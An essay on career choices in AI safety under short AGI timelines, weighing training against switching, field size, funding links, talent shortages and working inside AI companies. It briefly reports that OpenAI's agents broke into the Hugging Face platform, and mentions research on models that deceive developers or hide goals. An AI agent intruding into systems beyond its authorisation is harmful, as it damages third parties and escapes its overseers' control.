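In July, Narayanan gave nearly the opposite advice in the keynote that Normal Tech published. He said that people who expect AI to replace everything they do within a few years might reasonably try to get rich before their skills lose their value. He expects AI to amplify what people can do, so he thinks this is the best time to build skills that complement it, along with initiative, taste and judgement. In his view, anyone who bets on replacement and is wrong will have wasted perhaps the best years in history for learning.

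This is a good argument against giving up on learning. It doesn't answer Rodriguez directly, because the alternative he describes is making money, not trying to prevent a catastrophe. But his claim about amplification is relevant to the model. If training tripled a person's output instead of doubling it, three years of training would break even after four and a half years instead of six.

The longer forecasts also support training. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that even in the AI safety community, most people think the extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data on real work inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks than benchmark trends imply, and that the gap is widening. By contrast,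 Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown.

Forecasts also change faster than people can retrain. In late 2024, Nikola Jurkovic expected AGI in about three years, around 2027. In February 2026, he added a note to *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* that moved his median to the end of 2029, because his predictions for 2025 had been somewhat too bullish. In November, after METR's report on Anthropic, he revised the piece again and moved his median back to about the end of 2027. A student who turned down a three-year course because of the first forecast would have seemed mistaken in February and sensible in November. Jurkovic was right to revise his forecast as the evidence changed, but a student can't change degree plans with each revision.

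People who try to switch careers and fail are likely to lose income and seniority in their old profession, and to find interrupted training harder to resume at 40 than at 25. *An AI safety career switch postmortem* is a software developer's account of his failed attempt to move into the field. He urges readers to look for a survey of many people who have tried, instead of relying on his story. That is sound advice, since individual accounts show what failure is like but not how common it is, or how often a mistaken forecast is to blame. Rodriguez says that people who switch can return to their old work if humanity gets through the transition, but an employer will not always have kept their job open.

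### Students and doctoral candidates

In the model, training that lasts *k* years and doubles a person's output breaks even after 2*k* years. A doctoral candidate with one year left should finish unless the decisive moment will come within two years, while someone about to begin a five-year doctorate would need ten years to break even. If each year of the thesis produces half as much useful safety work as the person would have done without training, the break-even point falls to seven and a half years, so the choice of subject can matter nearly as much as the choice to enrol.

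A doctorate is also hard to resume after leaving. In its advice on switching from unrelated fields, 80,000 Hours warns that early-career academics who switch will probably weaken their academic prospects, though their research and writing skills may transfer to AI policy or technical safety. Tenured academics, by contrast, can write about AI without leaving their posts, and their standing may make the work more influential.

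Younger students have more reason to train first. Delaney thinks that high-school students should focus on longer timelines, and people inside AI companies and key government offices on very short ones, even if they all hold the same forecast. A sixteen-year-old can do little about 2027, so their work could matter almost only if timelines are long. Students also don't have to stay with their first subject. 80,000 Hours mentions students who want a career in biology because they did well in an international olympiad, and points out that a school competition is a poor reason to choose a career.

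Even 80,000 Hours still sees value in building career capital. Its *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026), published four months before Rodriguez's appeal, says the organisation will list fewer jobs unrelated to transformative AI but is keeping entry-level and junior ones for the career capital they provide.

### People in mid-career

Experienced managers, journalists and civil servants have already done most of the training. They lack knowledge of the field, but acquiring it may take months instead of years. Starting now is often the obvious choice for them if they can get hired, and the main risk is not finding a job.

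*Advice to pivot into AI safety is reasonably failure prone* models this risk with Alice, a senior software engineer in her mid-thirties. She gives about 10% of her income to effective charities and has saved enough to live on for six months while she looks for a role. Suppose, with invented figures, that she earns $200,000 a year and that a successful switch would do as much good each year as an extra $50,000 in donations. If she spends six months looking, she loses $100,000 in pay and the charities lose $10,000 in donations.

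If her work would matter for ten years, success brings nine and a half years of benefit, worth $475,000, so a chance of about 2.1% is enough to make up for the lost donations. If it would matter for only one year, success brings six months of benefit, worth $25,000, and she needs a 40% chance. A long search is therefore harder to justify when the deadline is near, even though starting is more urgent. In the one-year case, a 2.1% chance would be enough only if a month's work in 2027 were worth about 19 times as much as an ordinary month's. She can avoid most of this problem by looking for a role while still employed.

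People already in the field can change direction more easily. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, argues that most of those in nontechnical work are pursuing plans unlikely to produce results within 6 to 12 months, and should switch to ones that could. They have the contacts and background knowledge to do so in weeks, so the argument from short timelines applies more strongly to them than to the people Rodriguez was trying to recruit.

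### Skills that AI may soon replace

Training is also a bet that the skill will stay scarce. Suppose that AI catches up with the trained person's skill at the end of year 5, after which they do only 1 unit a year, the same as if they had never trained. By year 20 they have done 4 + 15 = 19 units, compared with 20 for someone who started at once. In the model, three years of training are worthwhile only if the advantage lasts for more than three years afterwards. Expecting the decisive moment to be far off is therefore not enough to justify training if AI takes over the particular skill much sooner.

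Writing software is the clearest example. *The twilight of the chatbots* reports a test by the research organisation Epoch in which Claude Opus 4.7, working alone for 14 hours at a cost of $251, built a package that would have taken people 2 to 17 weeks. When OpenAI's o3 model was new, *You should delay engineering heavy research* observed that AI was improving faster at carrying out research than at generating ideas for it. The post compares delaying such work to space travel, where a ship that leaves later with a better engine can overtake one that left earlier. A programming project that would take two years today should start six months from now if the tools will be twice as fast by then, because it would finish in eighteen months, including the wait.

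The post applies this only to work whose value does not depend on timing, which excludes much of what people would do in the short scenario. Its distinction between ideas and implementation may not last either, given Christiano's account of AI's recent progress in mathematics. Career capital also includes contacts, reputation and savings, which depend less on how well AI performs a task. A person whom legislators already trust will probably keep that advantage longer than someone who has just learned to train neural networks.

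### Plans for both dates

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He considers a plan bad if it needs time beyond 2027, and equally bad if it assumes everything happens in 2027 and has no fallback. The next table applies this test to four plans. In the last one, the person splits their time equally between work and training for six years.

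| Plan | Units by year 2 | By year 6 | By year 20 | Average of years 2 and 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start now and never train | 2 | 6 | 20 | 11 |
| Train for three years first | 0 | 6 | 34 | 17 |
| Work for two years, then train | 2 | 4 | 32 | 17 |
| Work and train half-time | 1 | 3 | 31 | 16 |

Working first and training later is as good as training first, and better if work in the short scenario is worth even slightly more. The threshold of 7 therefore applies only to people who could never train afterwards. This fits Delaney's point that switching from a short-term plan to a long-term one is easier than the reverse, because a long timeline leaves time to change.

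The mixed plans do worst if the moment comes in year 6, just after the person has spent time on training and before they have used it much. If years 2, 6 and 20 are equally likely, training first averages 13.3 units and working first 12.7, so the weight on year 2 has to be above 2 for working first to have the higher average. Working first also requires a useful job now and a course that will still accept the person later. A student who can defer a university place for two years has both if an employer offers them such a job, but without a job offer they gain nothing by turning the place down.

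*Enough about AI timelines* recommends choosing work that makes sense on any timeline, such as campaigning for a pause. A commenter on the post thinks people focus too much on a median year and would choose more robust plans if they considered the full range of dates. Most people cannot change jobs, but 80,000 Hours' *Feel powerless about AI risk?* suggests things they can do alongside their current one, such as telling friends and colleagues candidly what worries them. This may help if AI progresses quickly, and little is lost if it doesn't.

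If someone postpones training to work through 2027 and the world stays mostly unchanged, that would be a good time to start the training, but it would not show that the danger was imaginary. In *AI #194*, Mowshowitz expects critics to treat a quiet year as proof that the warnings were worthless, and says that forecasters who gave 2027 a real chance should lose only some credibility. Suppose someone trusts two forecasters equally, and one gave the event a 50% chance of happening in 2027 while the other gave it 10%. If it does not happen, they should put about 64% of their trust in the second forecaster and 36% in the first.

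## What AI safety work needs, and from whom

Whichever date someone plans for, they will be joining a small field. In the most recent detailed count, from September 2025, the equivalent of about 600 full-time people worked on technical AI safety research and about 500 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. The researcher who made that count estimated 300 and 100 for 2022. On these figures, the field grew by about 40% a year, from 400 people to 1,100.

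The researcher found organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then looked at their websites and guessed how many of their staff worked on safety. These guesses leave out academics who study safety outside safety organisations, and many Chinese groups. They also include 25 people at a Cambridge research centre, though a staff member there thought perhaps a quarter of the work was relevant. One organisation appears twice in the technical list, once with 10 staff and once with 40.

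The apparent fivefold growth in non-technical work is especially doubtful. Organisations that already existed in 2022 account for 294 of the 489 non-technical staff in the later count. They have probably hired people since 2022, but the estimate of 100 for that year probably also missed some of their existing staff. The number of technical staff has grown more steadily, by about 21% a year since 2010. If that continued, there were about 750 of them by autumn 2026. OpenAI alone grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 around the time of the count, nearly three times as many people as in the whole safety field.

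The largest employers in the count included the UK AI Security Institute, with 75 people, and the European AI Office, with 50. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI had about 40 each. But 55 of the 70 technical organisations had ten or fewer safety staff, and a group that small can rarely spare anyone to train newcomers.

### Work other than research

Some technical researchers work on alignment, or on ways to read what happens inside a model. Others work on control, which means preventing a model from doing harm even if its goals are wrong. METR and the UK AI Security Institute test models for dangerous abilities, and Apollo Research looks for signs that a model is deceiving its developers. 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk* also lists careers in policy, security, computer hardware and fieldbuilding, which means bringing people into the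 field and helping them find useful work.

Research reduces risk only if a company or government acts on it. Michael Dickens, who reviewed 77 organisations for the research group Rethink Priorities, concluded that the field does too little to make this happen. He wanted more people to explain safety proposals clearly and campaign until somebody adopts them. Anton Leicht writes in *The Flood* that Washington has only a handful of AI safety advocacy organisations, most of which think alike about tactics. He expects newly rich employees of AI companies to look for political causes to fund. He thinks that if all their money goes to these few groups, it could provoke a backlash against AI safety as a whole.

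AI safety work needs people to edit reports, organise meetings and make sure that everyone gets paid, and they can learn these skills in other fields. Without them, 80,000 Hours points out, researchers may write many reports that the right people never read. One of its writers used to write and edit material about religion and medieval history, and that writer's manager worked with a former critical care nurse in his first AI-related job. Newcomers still have to learn how AI systems work and who is already doing what.

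Anyone applying for a communications job should check whom the work serves. Marketing Brew's *AI brands are hiring to reshape narratives around safety* reports that OpenAI advertised for someone to shape how it presents its safety work to the public after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. The listing asked for candour about remaining uncertainties, and someone good in that job might improve what OpenAI publishes. But a company's spokesperson cannot do the work Dickens describes, which includes pressing the company to change.

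### Who funds whom

Coefficient Giving funds a large part of the field. Its grants support 80,000 Hours, the online courses of BlueDot Impact, the Berkeley research centre Constellation, and MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. It also gave $36 million to Redwood Research, one of the two groups OpenAI brought in to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face, according to Stan.

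Other funders are smaller or more specialised. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 428* links to the billionaire investor Jaan Tallinn, has recently focused on making AI go well. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* describes a plan to spend about $10 million on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer. AI companies also pay for outside research. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 per project, in credits for the company's own service.

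Advisers, funders and employers therefore overlap. Rodriguez's appeal, for example, passed on Zabel's advice about what to work on. Funders naturally support work they believe in, but when a funder, a careers adviser and an employer all give someone the same advice, it may come from a single source.

Commentators have similar ties. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, agreed to help evaluate applications to the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2026, and Mowshowitz has recommended grants for it three times. Both know the field well partly because of this work, so ignoring them would be a mistake. An independent check on their views would have to come from people with no role in the grants.

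Much AI safety funding also depends on the companies that safety researchers are meant to scrutinise. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) names the OpenAI Foundation and employees of AI companies as sources of funding, and suspects that Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz have much of their wealth invested in AI. He asked how likely these companies were to lose 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person he consulted reported an estimate of 10% from Claude, but would personally have guessed higher. A donor with half her wealth in AI shares would lose 40% of it if those shares fell by 80%. Another commenter wondered whether that would matter, since safety funding might be less valuable if AI had stalled, but it would still matter to employees whose organisations had to close.

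### Whether talent is scarce

Rodriguez says that many AI safety organisations cannot grow as fast as they need to because they can't find the right people, and that substantial funding is available for good projects. Grantmakers at Coefficient Giving say that many projects in the field lack a founder or need a couple of excellent hires. Yet capable people describe months of unsuccessful applications. Ryan Kidd, who helps to run MATS, applied unsuccessfully to two research organisations before he joined the MATS pilot programme.

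Acceptance rates are a poor way to decide between these accounts. If 100 people all apply to the same 20 employers, and each employer has one job, every employer accepts 1% of its applicants, but a fifth of the applicants find work. A low acceptance rate is therefore weak evidence of how many suitable people go without a job, and it doesn't show how many of the rejected applicants could have done the work.

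The two accounts are compatible if the shortage is mostly of people who can supervise others, because an organisation can then lack talent while turning away talented people. Suppose an organisation has five experienced researchers who can each supervise four newcomers, so it has room for 20 newcomers. If 200 people apply, it must reject 180, even if 100 could do useful work with guidance. Another 200 similar applicants would not help it grow, but one more experienced researcher would let it take on four more newcomers.

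Several facts fit this explanation. Delaney observes that many people in the field are still quite junior. Rodriguez reports that organisations want people who can direct their own work. Hazell estimates that there are 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers in the world, a shortage of experienced judgement that a large class of graduates cannot quickly fill. The opportunities Astral Codex Ten listed in September 2026 were for founders, mathematicians and employees of AI companies. Alexander admitted that he was still looking for a good answer for everyone else, and offered what he called a "boring boilerplate list", which included writing to one's representative and donating to candidates who cannot accept institutional money.

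New entry programmes also increasingly seek experienced people. The latest additions to *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) include a paid placement at Anthropic for established technical leaders and a fellowship for senior security professionals. Larkin warns that many programmes open applications only briefly, once or twice a year, and that many winter courses had already closed by October. Someone who decides in November to switch to AI safety may therefore find few places open, even if the field badly needs them.

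Employers' claims that they cannot find the right people still need some scepticism. An organisation may be unable to find them only at the salary it offers, especially when AI companies want the same engineers. It may also prefer leaving a post empty to risking a hire who needs training. Either choice can be sensible, but a higher salary or a training budget might then do more to fill the post than another appeal for applicants.

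What is in short supply can also change from year to year. Mowshowitz struggled to find worthy applications when he first recommended grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2021. By 2025, the fund had more good applications than it could support (Mowshowitz, 2025, *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*). A year later, the largest funder was advertising for founders.

For now, applicants who lack experience can show that they work well without supervision by finishing a project of their own, which gives an employer more information than a statement of concern about AI. Rodriguez describes a colleague who noticed a gap in how people find AI safety jobs and built a website to match candidates with roles. When 80,000 Hours began building new tools for its job board, someone who had seen the site recommended him, and he got a job. This is a single case, so it doesn't show how often such projects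 lead to work.

### How institutions have responded

80,000 Hours used to work on many global problems. In 2025 it announced that it would focus on helping people make the arrival of AGI go well. Its website still covers global health, factory farming and climate change, but all twelve posts in its newsletter between 24 September and 30 November 2026 were about AI. 80,000 Hours now also directs people to an AI adviser, which suggests roles based on their background. According to Alexander, the organisation's human advisers are too busy to see everyone.

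Coefficient Giving funds efforts to increase the number of people who work on AI risks, which it calls capacity building. Its capacity-building team gave away more than $150 million in 2025 and employed 11 people, a third of the organisation's AI grantmaking staff. The basic argument for capacity building is that persuading an equally able friend to spend a career on AI safety does more good than spending the same time on safety work directly.

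A year spent recruiting someone who then works for ten years can be ten times as valuable as a year of direct work, but only if the recruit would not have joined anyway and finds a useful job. If there was an 80% chance that the recruit would have joined anyway, the expected gain is two years. If, in addition, only one recruit in three finds a useful job, the gain falls to about eight months, less than the year the recruiter spent. The case for recruiting is therefore strong for programmes that find experienced people whom nobody else would have reached, and weak for those that add to a queue of similar beginners.

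Recruiting also takes time to produce results. If only next year matters, as in Rodriguez's appeal, someone who spends it all finding a replacement will have contributed nothing by the end. Coefficient Giving can still sensibly fund recruitment, because it doesn't know which years will matter either and can fund several plans at once, while an individual has to choose one.

The main evidence for capacity building is Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey of people who were working on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Coefficient Giving asked them to name the four greatest influences on their careers, without suggesting any. Of 329 respondents, 25% named a university group, 20% named 80,000 Hours, and 60% named at least one programme or organisation that the capacity-building team was funding.

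Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey is good evidence that such programmes influence people who stay in the field. It doesn't show how many others took part in the programmes and then did something else, or who would have found the field without help. Coefficient Giving also chose whom to ask and was partly assessing its own grants. The survey was too early to show whether 80,000 Hours' turn to AI in 2025 succeeded.

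A member of the capacity-building team argues that many recent recruits to METR, Redwood and Anthropic's safety teams would do more good by founding or joining organisations that bring in new people. But if experienced staff are the main shortage, an existing organisation may lose the person who was training its juniors. The move then helps only if the new organisation produces more experienced people than it takes.

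Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* also needs founders who are hard to find. It invites them to take on "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". According to Astral Codex Ten, a team can get up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation, with more for exceptional proposals. If each employee cost $250,000 a year (an invented figure), $20 million would pay for 40 people for two years. That is about as many safety researchers as Anthropic had in the 2025 count. Few people have managed a group of that size in any field, and fewer still also know which safety problems are worth solving.

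The Mathematical AI Safety Institute plans to recruit experienced mathematicians from outside AI safety. Its founder, the Fields Medal winner Jacob Tsimerman, aims to hire 10 to 30 by January 2027 and to have 30 to 100 by September. One hundred would be about a sixth of all the technical staff in the 2025 count. These recruits already know how to choose and pursue their own problems, so they may need less supervision than new graduates. They would still have to find mathematical problems whose answers would make AI systems safer.

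Alexander recommends the institute partly because he thinks AI cannot automate its work. The claim is surprising because AI has recently advanced faster in mathematics than in most subjects. Perhaps people will still have to choose the right definition of safety, even if AI can then do the proofs. Otherwise the mathematicians will have to finish their most useful work quickly, or spend their time checking what AI produces.

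Zabel's advice is designed for the case in which little time remains. As Rodriguez reports it, most people should do one of three things:

- influence AI companies, either as employees or by campaigning from outside
- work on policy that can take effect very quickly
- do safety research that can produce results soon

Rodriguez's examples include testing models at METR, working with the advocacy groups Encode and the Secure AI Project to press for state laws, and working with the Midas Project to tell the public what AI companies are doing. Zabel's list is most useful to people who already have experience the field lacks, such as those who work for a legislator or know how to run a campaign.

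It also leaves out work that would matter more on a longer timeline, such as basic research on a theory of alignment. This omission is reasonable in advice for short timelines, but the advice would be a poor plan for the entire field. If everyone followed it and advanced AI took another fifteen years, too few people would have the deeper knowledge needed by then.

### Working inside AI companies

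People who share these aims disagree most about whether to join a company that builds advanced AI. Staff at these companies have access to the newest models, so they can find problems before outsiders know the models exist. They can also put safety methods into use directly. Finding problems is much harder from outside. When METR reviewed Anthropic, it needed the company's permission to look and could not publish most of its best evidence.

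Zabel thinks that for people already at these companies, speaking up may matter more than anything else they do there. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Rob Wiblin says this might work because many employees want their company to behave well, and executives fear that a bad reputation will make staff leave or new staff harder to recruit. Rodriguez adds that employees will have this influence only until AI can do their jobs.

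One of Wiblin's examples is a draft federal law that Anthropic had been privately promoting. The federal government could halt the training of a dangerous model only if the Commerce Secretary convinced a single court in Washington that the risk was imminent, and each order would expire after 45 days. The draft would also have stopped states from requiring companies to publish safety plans or accept independent evaluations. Wiblin suspected that a loosely worded clause was meant to take away the states' power to halt a dangerous model.

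Public criticism had some effect. Dario Amodei said Anthropic could have handled the matter better, and the company promised to rewrite the parts about state law, but Wiblin thought the revised version would still leave states unable to halt training. He acknowledged that Anthropic had a reason not to give the federal executive wide powers, since some officials in the Trump administration had been hostile to the company. The case is better evidence for outside pressure than for joining the company. Anthropic promoted the draft privately, so it was hard for employees to object before the text leaked.

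Critics of joining AI companies worry that even safety staff help build advanced AI sooner. If safety work matters only until a decisive point, and one employee brings that point forward by one working day, then each of the 1,100 people in the safety field loses a day, for a total of five years of one person's work.

Most employees have a far smaller effect. If 3,000 people contribute equally to a company's progress, and that company alone sets the date, each brings it forward by about 0.07 working days a year. The field loses about 80 days of work as a result. A safety researcher who speeds up the company as much as an average employee would therefore do more good than harm, if a year of their research is as useful as anyone else's. The calculation leaves out the time that governments and the public would lose, and the result is much worse for the rare person who makes a breakthrough. The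 researchers who developed training from human feedback, for instance, did much more than an average employee to speed up the industry.

Joining an AI company can also affect a person's judgement. Employees often own shares, spend their days with colleagues who believe in the company, and may come to see every rival as more dangerous. Karnofsky, who was hesitant about general roles at AI companies in 2023, joined Anthropic in 2025. He may have had good reasons, including a chance to shape its safety policy, and his change of mind is not evidence that his judgement was compromised. But someone whose judgement was compromised would probably also feel that they had good reasons.

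Employees may also lose the freedom to criticise their company. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to disparage it, although he expected to lose his shares as a result. OpenAI gave up enforcing such agreements after journalists reported on them. In autumn 2026, 80,000 Hours accused AI companies of introducing new clauses that gag staff.

OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers that autumn, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to 80,000 Hours, they had been working to keep the company's models monitorable, meaning that people can see what the models are doing and why. Wiblin reports that all three learned of their dismissal in simultaneous meetings and that, by their account, each received a different and weak reason. OpenAI later cited a larger breach of trust without saying what it was, and the Wall Street Journal connected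 the dismissals to a leak investigation. Neither outsiders nor other employees can tell from this whether OpenAI punished dissent or enforced an ordinary confidentiality rule, and that uncertainty may be enough to keep employees quiet.

Acting together would make criticism less risky for employees, because a company that can easily replace one dissenting researcher would struggle to replace a hundred at once. Pamela Mishkin has organised the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to unite employees of several companies, and Cassie Pritchard is trying to start a labour union concerned with safety. Both efforts came after leading AI executives publicly agreed in September to slow the pace of development, and some employees want to hold the executives to that agreement. Neither effort has a track record yet.

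The case for joining is therefore strongest for someone who will work directly on safety or security and could afford to leave. Someone who needs the salary, or whose shares won't vest for several years, has much less power to object. In October, Wiblin advised staff to ask whether their current project is their best opportunity to delay AI that improves itself, or to stop it from going badly wrong, and to move immediately if it isn't. Before accepting an offer, people can apply the same test and write down what would make them resign.

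### What career changes have achieved

MATS reports that 80% of those who took part before 2025 went on to work on AI safety, and that 10% founded an organisation in the field. But MATS chooses people who already want to do this work. If 60% of participants would have entered the field anyway, MATS changed the careers of only 20%. Little comparable information exists about other technical fellowships.

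A few cases can be followed from training to results. Marius Hobbhahn paused his doctorate and joined MATS in early 2023. He concluded that AI systems that hide their real goals were the biggest problem and that nobody was testing for them, so he founded Apollo Research to do it. By 2025 Apollo had 19 technical staff, and Rodriguez now suggests it as one of the places to look for work. Coefficient Giving included his story in a set of testimonials from people whose work it admires, so the set leaves out anyone who switched careers and achieved nothing.

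It is harder to tell whether any of this has made AI safer. Apollo's tests may have led companies to fix dangerous behaviour, but without the tests the companies might have found it themselves a month later. Safety research can also have unintended effects. Counting the people who stay in the field does not help with either problem, because someone can work on AI safety for ten years without changing what any company or government does.

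Training programmes could at least measure their own effect on careers. A fellowship with more good applicants than places could choose among the borderline ones by lottery, then compare what those who won a place and those who didn't had done five years later. Independent reviewers could judge which work was useful without knowing who had won a place. The results would come too late for someone deciding what to do in 2027.
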